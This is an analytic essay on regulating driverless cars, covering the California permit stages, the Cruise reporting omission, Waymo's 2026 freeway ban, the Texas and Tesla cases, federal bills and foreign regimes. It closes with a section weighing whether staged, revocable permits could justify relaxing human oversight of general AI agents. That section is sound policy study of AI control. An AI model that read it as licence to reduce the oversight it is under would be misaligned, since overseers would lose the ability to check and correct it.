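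After the meeting at which officials accused Cruise of misleading them, one of its vice presidents told colleagues she had learned that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". The rules increased that reliance at the later permit stages by requiring companies to report less as they earned more freedom. Cruise understood that a company had to send the DMV a written description of a crash only if the car was operating under a testing permit. Its car was operating under a deployment permit, so the only form it filed with the DMV contained insurance information.

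California has since closed that gap by requiring companies to send the DMV copies of their NHTSA crash reports after deployment as well as during testing. The DMV would not have learned about the dragging from such copies before the suspension, because Cruise had left it out of both reports it had filed by then. NHTSA found the omission only because it had also asked for the video, according to its announcement of the consent order.

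## The oversight that remains when no one is in the car

People outside a driverless car still oversee it, but most of them learn of a problem only when the car signals for help or someone reports it. They are slower than a safety driver, though some can act on thousands of cars at once. The table's times for the company and the DMV come from Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026.

| Overseer | What usually prompts action | Time to act | Reach |
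|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | What the driver sees | Moments | One car |
| Remote assistant | A request from the car | Seconds, or minutes if requests pile up | One car at a time |
| Emergency officials | A fire, crash or crime | Two minutes for the company to pass on an order | All the company's cars near the scene |
| The company | A cluster of incidents | One day | The whole fleet |
| The DMV | Reports, complaints or news | Six days | The whole fleet in California |

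### Remote assistance

The California DMV's rules let a remote assistant advise a car, give it a new goal, or alert it that it needs to stop safely. Remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, depends much more on the connection. At 65 miles per hour a car covers 29 metres every second, so a remote driver who sees the road half a second late will brake about 15 metres late, before allowing for reaction time. A remote assistant can tolerate that delay because the car does the driving.

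The 2026 rules set qualifications and training for both jobs, and the California DMV applies them to deployed cars as well as test cars. In its safety case, a company must also explain what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and which camera views and other data they receive.

Unlike a safety driver, who decides when to intervene, a remote assistant usually waits for the car to request help. Remote assistance therefore works best for difficulties that the software can recognise, such as a double-parked van. If the software does not detect its own mistake, it will not request help. Cruise's software did not recognise that a woman was underneath the car, and Waymo's cars have driven into roadworks that their software failed to recognise. An assistant who happened to be watching might notice, but companies save money on remote staff by not having someone watch every car.

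Companies publish little about how often their cars need help. In November 2023 Cruise disclosed that its cars were in remote assistance sessions 2 to 4% of the time and started a session every four or five miles. It had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. On those figures, an assistant would be busy 30 to 80% of the time, which leaves some spare time on an ordinary day.

That slack can vanish if many cars need help at once. If half of a group of 20 cars call one assistant at the same moment and each call takes 30 seconds, the last car waits four and a half minutes, possibly in a traffic lane. Waymo described a similar problem after the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when its cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights built up into a backlog. Staffing that is adequate on average can therefore fall short in an emergency, when clear streets matter most.

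### Emergency crews and crash records

Fire crews and police used to be able to wave at a driver or knock on the window, but they had trouble getting driverless cars to move. In a legal filing, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, counted more than 50 times that driverless cars had impeded first responders by 7 August 2023. Some of the cars had driven over fire hoses.

California now requires driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Emergency officials, including dispatchers, can also send an "emergency geofencing message" telling a company to keep its cars away from a place. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit if its cars do not comply.

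This gives a fire captain some power over every car in a fleet, which no safety driver had. But the two minutes are for sending the order, and a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers more than three-quarters of a mile in that time. An order also can't move a car that has broken down. Roadworks seem to fall outside the rule, because the DMV defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. A road crew that closes a lane for planned work has to rely on the cars to respond correctly to its cones and signs.

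Deployed cars must also carry a data recorder, separate from any other that the law requires. It stores technical information about the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. That could help an investigator work out why a car hit something, but it would have missed the worst part of the Cruise crash, which came after the impact. It also wouldn't document a car driving through a closed lane without hitting anything.

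### Restricting a permit

The DMV oversees fleets mainly through its power to withdraw permission. The 2026 rules let the agency restrict a fleet's size, where it operates, how fast it drives and in what weather, according to Sierra Daily News. The agency can also limit a fleet's hours or require a company to put a test driver back in the car.

When the DMV suspended Cruise in 2023, it took the company's driverless cars off every street in the state. A narrower order is easier to justify on uncertain evidence because it causes less disruption. Suppose the DMV thinks there is a probability *p* that a fleet will seriously hurt someone before an investigation ends. If that harm is *H* and the disruption from intervening is *C*, intervening is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If barring the fleet from freeways would prevent the same harm as a full suspension with a tenth of the disruption,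 the DMV could justify it at a tenth of the probability.

A narrow restriction works only if the regulator has diagnosed the fault correctly. A freeway ban protects people from a fault that appears only on freeways. If a car misreads cones or police officers, it may make the same mistake on a city street, although lower speeds should reduce the harm. In 2023 the DMV extended Cruise's suspension to its test cars for a similar reason.

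The California DMV can act immediately only if it finds an imminent hazard. A hazard can meet the agency's definition even if nobody has been hurt and the cause is unknown. The agency has to judge the risk while the facts are still coming in.

After that, the company bears most of the burden of proof, as it did in its original application. The restriction stays in place until the company persuades the DMV that it has corrected the fault. A company can contest an order, but the order may stay in force in the meantime, as Cruise's suspension would have.

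As the Cruise case showed, the DMV can act only on hazards it learns about. If a deployed car drives through a closed lane without crashing or getting stuck, the incident will not appear in the company's routine reports of collisions and immobilised vehicles. A police officer who sees it can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the DMV can ask the company for information about an incident, but both steps require someone to notice what happened.

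### Waymo's freeway incidents

Waymo's first reported incursions into construction zones in 2026 were in the Phoenix area. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into the zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

A passenger in a driverless car can see it make a mistake but has little power to correct it. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars with his fiancée, told CBS News that it sped up among construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. In a post quoted in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), Slade wrote that he had "felt utterly helpless".

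Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. The company paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo may have tried to contain the problem before. The recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) also mentions freeway restrictions, apparently imposed after the Phoenix incidents, that lasted until Waymo had improved its response to closures.

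On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo wrote in its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it did not recognise the zone or because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

These faults need different remedies. Better recognition would help a car that did not detect the cones. A car that detected them but swerved between them to avoid a truck needs to be better at judging which danger is worse. Neither car would be likely to ask a remote assistant for help, since the first has detected no problem and the second has already chosen a response.

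On 30 July, after a pause of about ten weeks, Waymo announced that it was returning to freeways. It would start in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. SFist reported that Waymo had updated its routing and added "advanced scene recognition" for construction zones.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on a later recall filing that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. They involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, although the June recall had covered only the fifth. The earliest came two months after freeway service resumed. If there were no incidents in August and September, the July update would have appeared to work for longer than many trials last.

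Two events in early November prompted the DMV to act. In the first, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said this happened on 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

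Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Groveman placed the Burlingame incident before the update, so either Wilkins and Groveman date the same incident differently, or Waymo's latest correction failed within days and three more cars made the same mistake.

### The ban of 11 November

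On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Groveman called the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), he said the latest incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after 18 May. That phrase could refer to Waymo's own pause, limits from the DMV, or both.

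Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, but this is only slightly reassuring. The recall filings describe about 24 cars entering closed freeway lanes or construction zones in 2026. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the risk of injury each time could still be as high as one in eight. Road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV had good reason not to wait until someone was hurt.

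The ban did not affect most of Waymo's business. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Some riders faced longer journeys. The same day, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

The DMV did not tell the public about any of this until 17 November. The delay mattered little to riders, since the cars had already left the freeways, but for six days outsiders could not assess a decision that the agency considered urgent.

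Waymo can still test on California freeways with a human at the wheel, because the restriction applies to its deployment and driverless testing permits but not to its drivered testing permit. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says that Waymo's freeway testing with safety drivers may take place outside California, but the DMV's published description of the ban does not require that. On freeways, the DMV has in effect moved Waymo back to the first stage of the permit system.

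The ban was still in force on 26 November, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026), and by early December there were no reports that the DMV had lifted it. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed its new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

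The most important effect of the ban may be that Waymo has to convince someone else before its cars can return. Waymo acted quickly in May, before the DMV announced any order, and a company's ability to stop its fleet overnight is a useful safeguard. But in July Waymo also decided for itself that its correction was good enough. It had the most data and the best engineers for that decision, but it also had the most to gain from reopening the service.

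### Evidence for lifting the ban

To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. This requirement covers more than the fault that led to the ban. Including emergency vehicles makes sense because the incident on Interstate 280 had nothing to do with roadworks. The DMV has not announced how many successful tests it would require.

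Ordinary road testing would take a long time to show whether the software had improved. If 1,000 Waymos were regularly using freeways during the 37 days in which the eight incidents occurred, there was one incident per 4,600 car-days, or about three months of driving by fifty test cars. By the rule of three, those fifty cars would have to drive for about nine months without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the software was better than before.

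Waymo can get evidence faster by seeking out difficult situations. It can build closures on a test track, vary the cones and lighting, and send cars with safety drivers through real roadworks. It can also replay recordings of the earlier incidents to see what the new software would do. The DMV should give more weight to the number and variety of closures the cars have handled than to the number of miles they have driven.

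The safety drivers' takeovers would also be useful evidence, for example when a driver takes over because a test car is heading for a gap between the cones. Now that disengagement reports are gone, the DMV may need to ask Waymo to report every takeover near a closure, including those the company does not consider system failures.

### Getting permission back from the CPUC

The CPUC's rules automatically suspend a company's authority to carry passengers when the DMV suspends or revokes the matching permit. The freeway ban only restricted Waymo's permits, so the company could keep selling rides on other roads.

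The rules for resuming service were less clear. The CPUC's 2018 decision on pilot programmes required the commission to determine for itself, after the DMV reinstated a company's permit, that the company could safely resume service. The 2020 decision on deployment said only that the CPUC's suspension would last until the DMV acted, and did not make clear whether the commission then had to approve anything.

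Companies and local agencies disagreed about how to resolve this. Zoox wanted staff to be able to restore a deployment permit after an isolated incident, but wanted commissioners to handle systemic safety problems. San Francisco's transport agency wanted staff to reinstate permits only for the pilot program with safety drivers, and only if the suspension didn't involve safety or misleading customers or the commission. California's airports wanted a safety driver aboard after any reinstatement in the pilot programs.

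Commissioner Baker's draft of September 2026 proposed a compromise. A company would have to show CPUC staff that it had resolved the original problem and that the DMV had reinstated its permit. Staff could then restore the company's authority or refer a difficult case to the commissioners.

The commissioners adopted a version more favourable to the companies on 3 December, as Decision D.26-12-001. According to Teslarati, DMV reinstatement can now be enough to restore a permit that the CPUC suspended only because of the DMV's action, unless there is a passenger-safety issue within the CPUC's own jurisdiction.

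There is a good argument for this. The DMV is responsible for judging whether the cars drive safely, and a second review of the same software by an agency with less expertise could add months of delay without making the cars much safer. But a second agency may notice something the first missed, and Cruise failed to tell either agency about the dragging. A company that misled the DMV about a crash may also have misled its passengers about the risk. Much will depend on how broadly the CPUC interprets passenger safety.

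The decision also requires companies in the driverless pilot, and those deploying cars with safety drivers, to disclose where and when their cars may operate. Until now, only companies in the driverless deployment programme had to make this public through the CPUC. The CPUC's draft called for a map, the cities and counties covered, hours, road types, weather and speeds, with updates due within one business day of a change approved by the DMV. The adopted version lets staff link to the DMV's postings.

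Tesla objected that operational design domains contain trade secrets. The commissioners rejected that objection for basic facts about the domains, but did not require deeper technical details. With a published domain, a resident who sees an empty car on a freeway can check whether it is allowed there, but not how well it drives.

### The conditions for taking permission back

California could reverse its decision about freeways partly because Waymo's failures happened in public. Passengers filmed them, police officers chased the cars, and cones marked the areas the cars should not have entered. People could recognise the mistakes without understanding the software. A car that follows too closely, or reacts a little late to cyclists, may be just as dangerous without producing a video that people share. The DMV is less able to act on such faults because they may show up only in data that the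 company holds.

Waymo could also stop its fleet quickly. The company stated in its June filing that it owned every affected vehicle, so it did not have to persuade thousands of customers to install an update or give up a feature. It could keep cars off freeways largely by rerouting them. A manufacturer that had sold driverless cars to the public would find this harder, especially if some owners could not drive.

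Finally, people could still make their journeys. Waymo's cars could take surface streets, and anyone in a hurry could drive or hire a human driver. Half a million trips a week is a large business, but it is a small part of travel in California. If the state had depended on driverless cars for most of its freeway traffic, an immediate ban would have stranded many people, and the DMV would have been under great pressure not to impose one.

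This last condition could weaken as the industry grows. Zoox already carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle without the usual equipment for a human driver, and the CPUC notes that it lacks windshield wipers, a rear-view mirror and a speedometer. The DMV can order a company to put a test driver back in the car only if the car has a driver's seat and a way to steer. A company with a purpose-built fleet would have to bring in different vehicles or stop driving.

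## Who has the authority to remove the driver

In California, Waymo needed a state agency's permission to remove its safety drivers. In much of the United States, the company makes that decision itself. Other countries divide the decision between national and local authorities. These decision-makers have different information and different reasons to hurry or wait.

| Decider | What it knows best | What it wants | Who holds it to account |
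|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | What several companies have filed | No disaster on its watch, and a working industry | The governor, the legislature and the courts |
| Legislature | What voters will accept | Safety, investment and re-election | Voters |
| City | What happens on its own streets | Clear roads, reliable buses and local jobs | Local voters |
| Company | Its software and sensor records | Revenue and a good reputation | Shareholders, customers and the courts |

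### The votes of August 2023

California splits the decision to remove the driver between the Department of Motor Vehicles and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and gives cities no part in it. San Francisco tested that arrangement in 2023, when the CPUC considered resolutions TL-19144 on Waymo and TL-19145 on Cruise.

The resolutions let both companies charge fares throughout San Francisco, day and night, which gave them a reason to run many more cars. According to the CPUC's announcement (2023), both could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, and Cruise could also charge for them in some areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

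The city's transport agencies had protested Waymo's application in January. SFMTA pointed out that the application covered more than 95% of the city's road miles and would leave further expansion to "the company's sole discretion". The agencies wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, let the fleet grow only in set steps, and publish performance data for 30 days before each expansion.

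By the summer they had more evidence. SFMTA's *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) describes almost 600 incidents in a year in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly, drove erratically or otherwise got in the way. Waymo reported that it had to send someone to retrieve a car 58 times, with an average response time of ten minutes. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, testified that a fire can double in size in one minute.

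The commission granted none of the city's requests. It reasoned in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely, so the commission would not narrow the area the DMV had approved or limit the fleet. It called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions.

That was a harsh way to treat the city's evidence, because companies had no duty to report these incidents. San Francisco had to rely on whatever residents and city workers sent in, and only the state could have required more systematic reporting. But the reports were weak evidence against Waymo in particular. The city acknowledged that most of the incidents in its January protest involved other companies' cars, and that it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less.

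Both resolutions passed by three votes to one on 10 August, with Genevieve Shiroma opposed and one commissioner absent. According to Mission Local (2023), Shiroma wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes, and asked her colleagues to wait until November. John Reynolds, a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, did not recuse himself and voted in favour. He acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed the cars could make the roads safer.

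The DMV suspended Cruise 75 days later. Waiting until November might not have prevented the crash that led to the suspension, since Cruise could already run driverless cars throughout the city as long as it did not charge for rides.

### San Francisco's appeal

The city asked the commission to put both decisions on hold, claiming that it would suffer "serious harm", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). In September the city applied for a rehearing, arguing that the commission had used too informal a procedure, failed in its legal duty to protect the public, and ignored the state's environmental review law.

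In the dispute over Waymo, the city's lawyers argued before the California Court of Appeal that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The court ruled for the commission on 14 January 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. It held that Waymo had met the requirements the commission set in 2020 and that the commission had acted within its authority, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*.

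The three justices also rejected the city's estimate that Waymo's cars crashed more often than the average human driver. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the city extrapolated from limited data and did not account for factors such as whether people were driving in rural areas. Waymo's later record suggests the court was right to distrust the estimate.

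A court reviewing an agency for abuse of discretion asks whether the agency stayed within its powers and had a reasonable basis for its decision, not whether it made the best choice. Here the court deferred to the commission, which had deferred to the DMV, so neither decided whether it would have been wiser to let Waymo expand in smaller steps.

### The push for local control

Los Angeles had asked the commission to let cities issue their own permits and decide how many driverless cars could operate and where. The commission refused to delegate its authority and replied that cities could enforce traffic law. That was little help in 2023, when San Francisco said it lacked the tools to enforce the Vehicle Code against driverless cars and California had not yet created its notices of noncompliance for them.

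The campaign revived as Waymo prepared to enter new cities. In January 2026 the board of San Diego's transit agency voted 12–1 to urge the Legislature and the governor to restore cities' right to decide whether to allow driverless vehicles. In KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026), Sean Elo-Rivera, the council member behind the proposal, raised concerns about drivers' livelihoods, democracy and safety. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, welcomed Waymo. In San Francisco, after a Waymo killed a popular neighbourhood cat, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder planned a bill to let counties decide.

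California's cities cannot approve or refuse a robotaxi service. On 29 October, Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside a CPUC meeting, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Local transport officials renewed their push for local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

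### Arizona and Texas

Arizona left the decision mainly to companies. Under an executive order that Governor Doug Ducey signed on 1 March 2018, a company could run cars with nobody inside once it had told the state in writing that the cars could obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition. The order set no minimum mileage and did not require the state to review the company's evidence. The legislature put similar terms into law in 2021.

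Seventeen days after Ducey signed the order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's safety driver had been looking at her phone. Arizona had made permission easy to get, but the governor could still withdraw it, and Ducey suspended Uber's testing the week after the crash.

A 2017 Texas law let companies run driverless cars without a special permit if the vehicles were insured, registered, fitted with a recording device and able to obey traffic laws. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Since 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run a commercial driverless service, under Senate Bill 2807 of 2025. To get it, a company certifies that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and gives the state a plan for emergency crews. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend, restrict or revoke the authorisation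 if the vehicles endanger the public.

The new law gives Texas a register of driverless vehicles and a way to stop them. It does not require a safety case or a minimum number of test miles, so the company still decides when its system is ready.

Waymo's low crash rate includes its driving in Phoenix, where it faced few formal requirements, so its safety does not seem to depend on California's permits. Cruise also obtained those permits. This suggests that the company matters more to safety than the entry rules, but the evidence comes from only two companies. A state that relies on companies to be careful also needs every one of them to be careful.

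### Tesla in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, whom it called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor could stop the car from that seat but could not readily steer it. In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides with no monitor aboard, and it did not need approval from Texas to do so.

Tesla's cars drove 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas alone between 22 January and 18 October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). That is about twelve times the driverless mileage California requires before deployment, but no regulator had judged Tesla's safety case before the cars drove those miles. On 11 November, the day California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, Tesla began running its cars in Dallas around the clock with nobody at the wheel.

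On 3 September Tesla had also put a new car, the Cybercab, into service in Austin. It has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Under federal law, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets national safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well a car drives itself.

One of the standards requires a foot control for the brakes. A manufacturer that cannot meet a standard may apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox received one in August 2026 for its own car without a steering wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Tesla had not applied for an exemption and instead certified that the Cybercab met every standard that applied to it.

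NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day of the launch. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), and NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some federal safety standards did not apply to them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standards under which the car complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

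Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep its entire answer confidential. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the only substantial document left public was a 30-page guide for emergency crews. NHTSA had not announced a finding by early December.

The number of Cybercabs on the Texas register grew from 45 at the launch to 773 on 17 November, though some may not have been carrying passengers. Tesla had also begun inviting selected customers to buy one, with deliveries planned for December. If NHTSA finds that the cars do not comply, it may have to deal with private owners as well as Tesla's fleet.

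### Federal proposals

NHTSA may change the rule before the dispute is over. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the braking performance requirements. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, also wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. That would give the United States its first national test of how these cars drive. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until the changes are final.

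Congress has considered a broader change in the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. The bill would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case before selling an automated vehicle or putting it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer would judge its own safety case and show it to the federal government on request. States could not ban the sale or introduction of a vehicle that had a safety case.

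The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would let states keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance and congestion. The bill does not mention permits to operate, so the courts might have to decide whether California could still require 50,000 test miles or refuse a driverless permit.

The bill would stop states from requiring companies to report serious crashes to state agencies, which would instead get the information from a federal database. Companies would have at least 30 days after a crash to file a report. California suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash, when a report under this bill might not yet have been due.

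A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026) lists it as still in committee in August. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. The Center for Auto Safety (2026) had told the subcommittee that a draft would remove companies' accountability to state and local governments.

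Automated trucks have attracted more agreement. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national standard. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that an automated truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. A human operator would have to stay aboard any automated vehicle that carries placarded hazardous materials or whose passengers are mainly children. The House transport committee approved the bill 62–2 on 22 May 2026, sending it to the full House, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq.

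### Britain, Germany and Japan

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle legally drives itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car with an attentive safety driver therefore does not count as self-driving, however well its software performs.

The transport secretary authorises vehicles under safety principles that must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average motorist, and British courts already use almost the same words to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. The Act does not express the standard as a crash rate, so the principles and the officials who apply them will have to specify how a company can show that its vehicles meet it.

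Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety information from the government can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Those penalties might have changed how Cruise's managers weighed disclosure on the morning after their crash. Under the Act, a driverless service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, a power that California's cities lack. In 2025 the government said it expected the full system to be working in the second half of 2027. Some writers already see the system as a model for licensing AI agents.

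Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the state concerned approves the area where it will run. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly.

Since April 2023, when a change to Japan's Road Traffic Act took effect, a company has needed permission to operate a vehicle there without a driver. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, grants the permission, but it must first hear from the mayor of any municipality where the vehicle will run. Mayors can raise local problems but have no veto.

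### Arguments for each decider

An expert regulator can compare companies, demand evidence and act quickly without going to court. The main worry is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Moves like Reynolds's, from the CPUC to Cruise and back, raise this suspicion. The Los Angeles Times (2023) also reported that when someone requested Waymo's crash records in 2021, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order preventing their release. But the DMV also shut down Cruise's driverless service and barred Waymo from freeways, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. Publishing more of the evidence would make it easier to tell whether the DMV was being too lenient.

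A regulator can also be too cautious. People will blame it for a death caused by a car it approved, but rarely for the crashes human drivers have while it deliberates. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles its cars drive in place of people. If a three-month delay kept a fleet that safe from driving 25 million miles, it would result in about 78 more injury crashes. For a new fleet that would have driven 250,000 miles, the delay would result in less than one more.

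Delay therefore does little harm at the start, when regulators know least about a system, and a lot of harm once a large fleet has been shown to be safe. But a regulator does not know in advance that a new company will be as safe as Waymo, and if its cars turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers, delay prevents injuries. Waiting is most useful when it will produce information that could change the decision, such as the answers Shiroma wanted about emergency scenes.

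A legislature has a better claim to settle questions of value, such as how safe is safe enough, who pays after a crash and what happens to people who drive for a living. Engineers have no special authority on these questions. But legislators cannot review each version of a company's software, and they can take a long time to agree, as they have on the SELF DRIVE Act. Britain deals with this by having Parliament set the standard and a minister apply it.

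Cities deal with many of the problems when driverless cars fail. San Francisco recorded blocked fire engines and delayed trams before the state required anyone to count them. The usual argument against city permits is that needing one from each of California's more than 480 cities would make a regional service nearly impossible, and that some cities would use the power to protect taxi drivers from competition. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the state's approval of Waymo's expansion. Cities could have a useful role without a veto, for example by setting conditions on pick-up points or roads near fire stations, which they know more about than a state agency does.

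The company knows its own system best and has a lot to lose from a serious crash, so it may act before a regulator does, as Waymo did when it paused freeway rides in May 2026. But the company collects the revenue from an early launch, while much of the risk falls on pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to it. Courts can make a company pay for the injuries it causes, but only afterwards, and only if the facts come out. Competition can also push a company to launch early, because it may lose customers to a rival if it waits for better evidence.

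## The argument for giving general AI permits in stages

California's permits are also a method: give a machine some freedom within limits, collect evidence, and keep the power to take the freedom back. Nothing in that method is specific to cars. The argument for applying it to general AI runs as follows:

1. When California let companies remove their safety drivers, it relaxed human oversight of an AI system.
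2. Permission that was staged, limited and revocable kept the resulting harm acceptable.
3. General AI resembles driverless cars in the respects that made this work.
4. People should therefore relax their oversight of general AI in the same way.

Most of the dispute is about the resemblance, but the other premises also need qualifying. California kept audits and the power to stop a fleet, so it set a precedent for replacing one kind of oversight with others, not for removing oversight altogether. The premise about harm includes the claim that the permits prevented it. Waymo also has a good record in Phoenix, where it needed little permission, which suggests that the permits may not be the reason.

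The argument also needs a reason to want less oversight. With cars, the reasons were cheaper rides and fewer crashes. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the practical reason that people cannot approve every step as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

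The conclusion can be read in two ways. An optimist might take it to mean that people should give general AI more freedom because permits make this safe. A more cautious reader might accept only that general AI should not get more freedom without such a process. A regulator with the cautious view could run the process for years and never grant a permit. Most of the published work is closer to the cautious reading.

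### Staged approval on the model of drug trials

London and Danks (2018), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for staged permission in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, though for cars and not for general AI. They start from the performance standards that governments usually set for vehicle parts, such as a requirement that brakes stop a car within a certain distance. Such a standard works because the tester knows the conditions in which people will use the brakes, or can rely on a driver to judge them. But an automated car has to work out for itself what situation it is in, and nobody can write a complete standard for it without listing all those situations in advance, which is impossible.

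Medicine has a similar problem, because doctors often do not know exactly when or why a new drug works. Regulators therefore let it reach more people as the evidence builds up. London and Danks propose the same for cars, in three phases:

- **Early-phase testing:** developers use simulations and closed tracks to find the conditions in which the system fails.
- **Transitional testing:** the car drives on real roads under close monitoring, in easy conditions at first, with tests designed to put it in particular situations.
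- **Confirmatory testing:** the car drives in ordinary conditions, initially with trained engineers who log every intervention, so that the regulator can measure its reliability.

The regulator could withhold approval, monitor vehicles after approving them, require changes and compel companies to disclose all their data. A mileage threshold would not have satisfied London and Danks, who consider a claim of two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" without details of where the car drove.

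Their most useful idea for general AI is that a regulator should approve an "ensemble", which includes the hardware, the software and the assumptions about where the system will work. A truck that travels between a few depots becomes a different ensemble if its owner sends it to any address in the city, even if the code doesn't change. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that can read a calendar needs new evidence before it gets access to a bank account.

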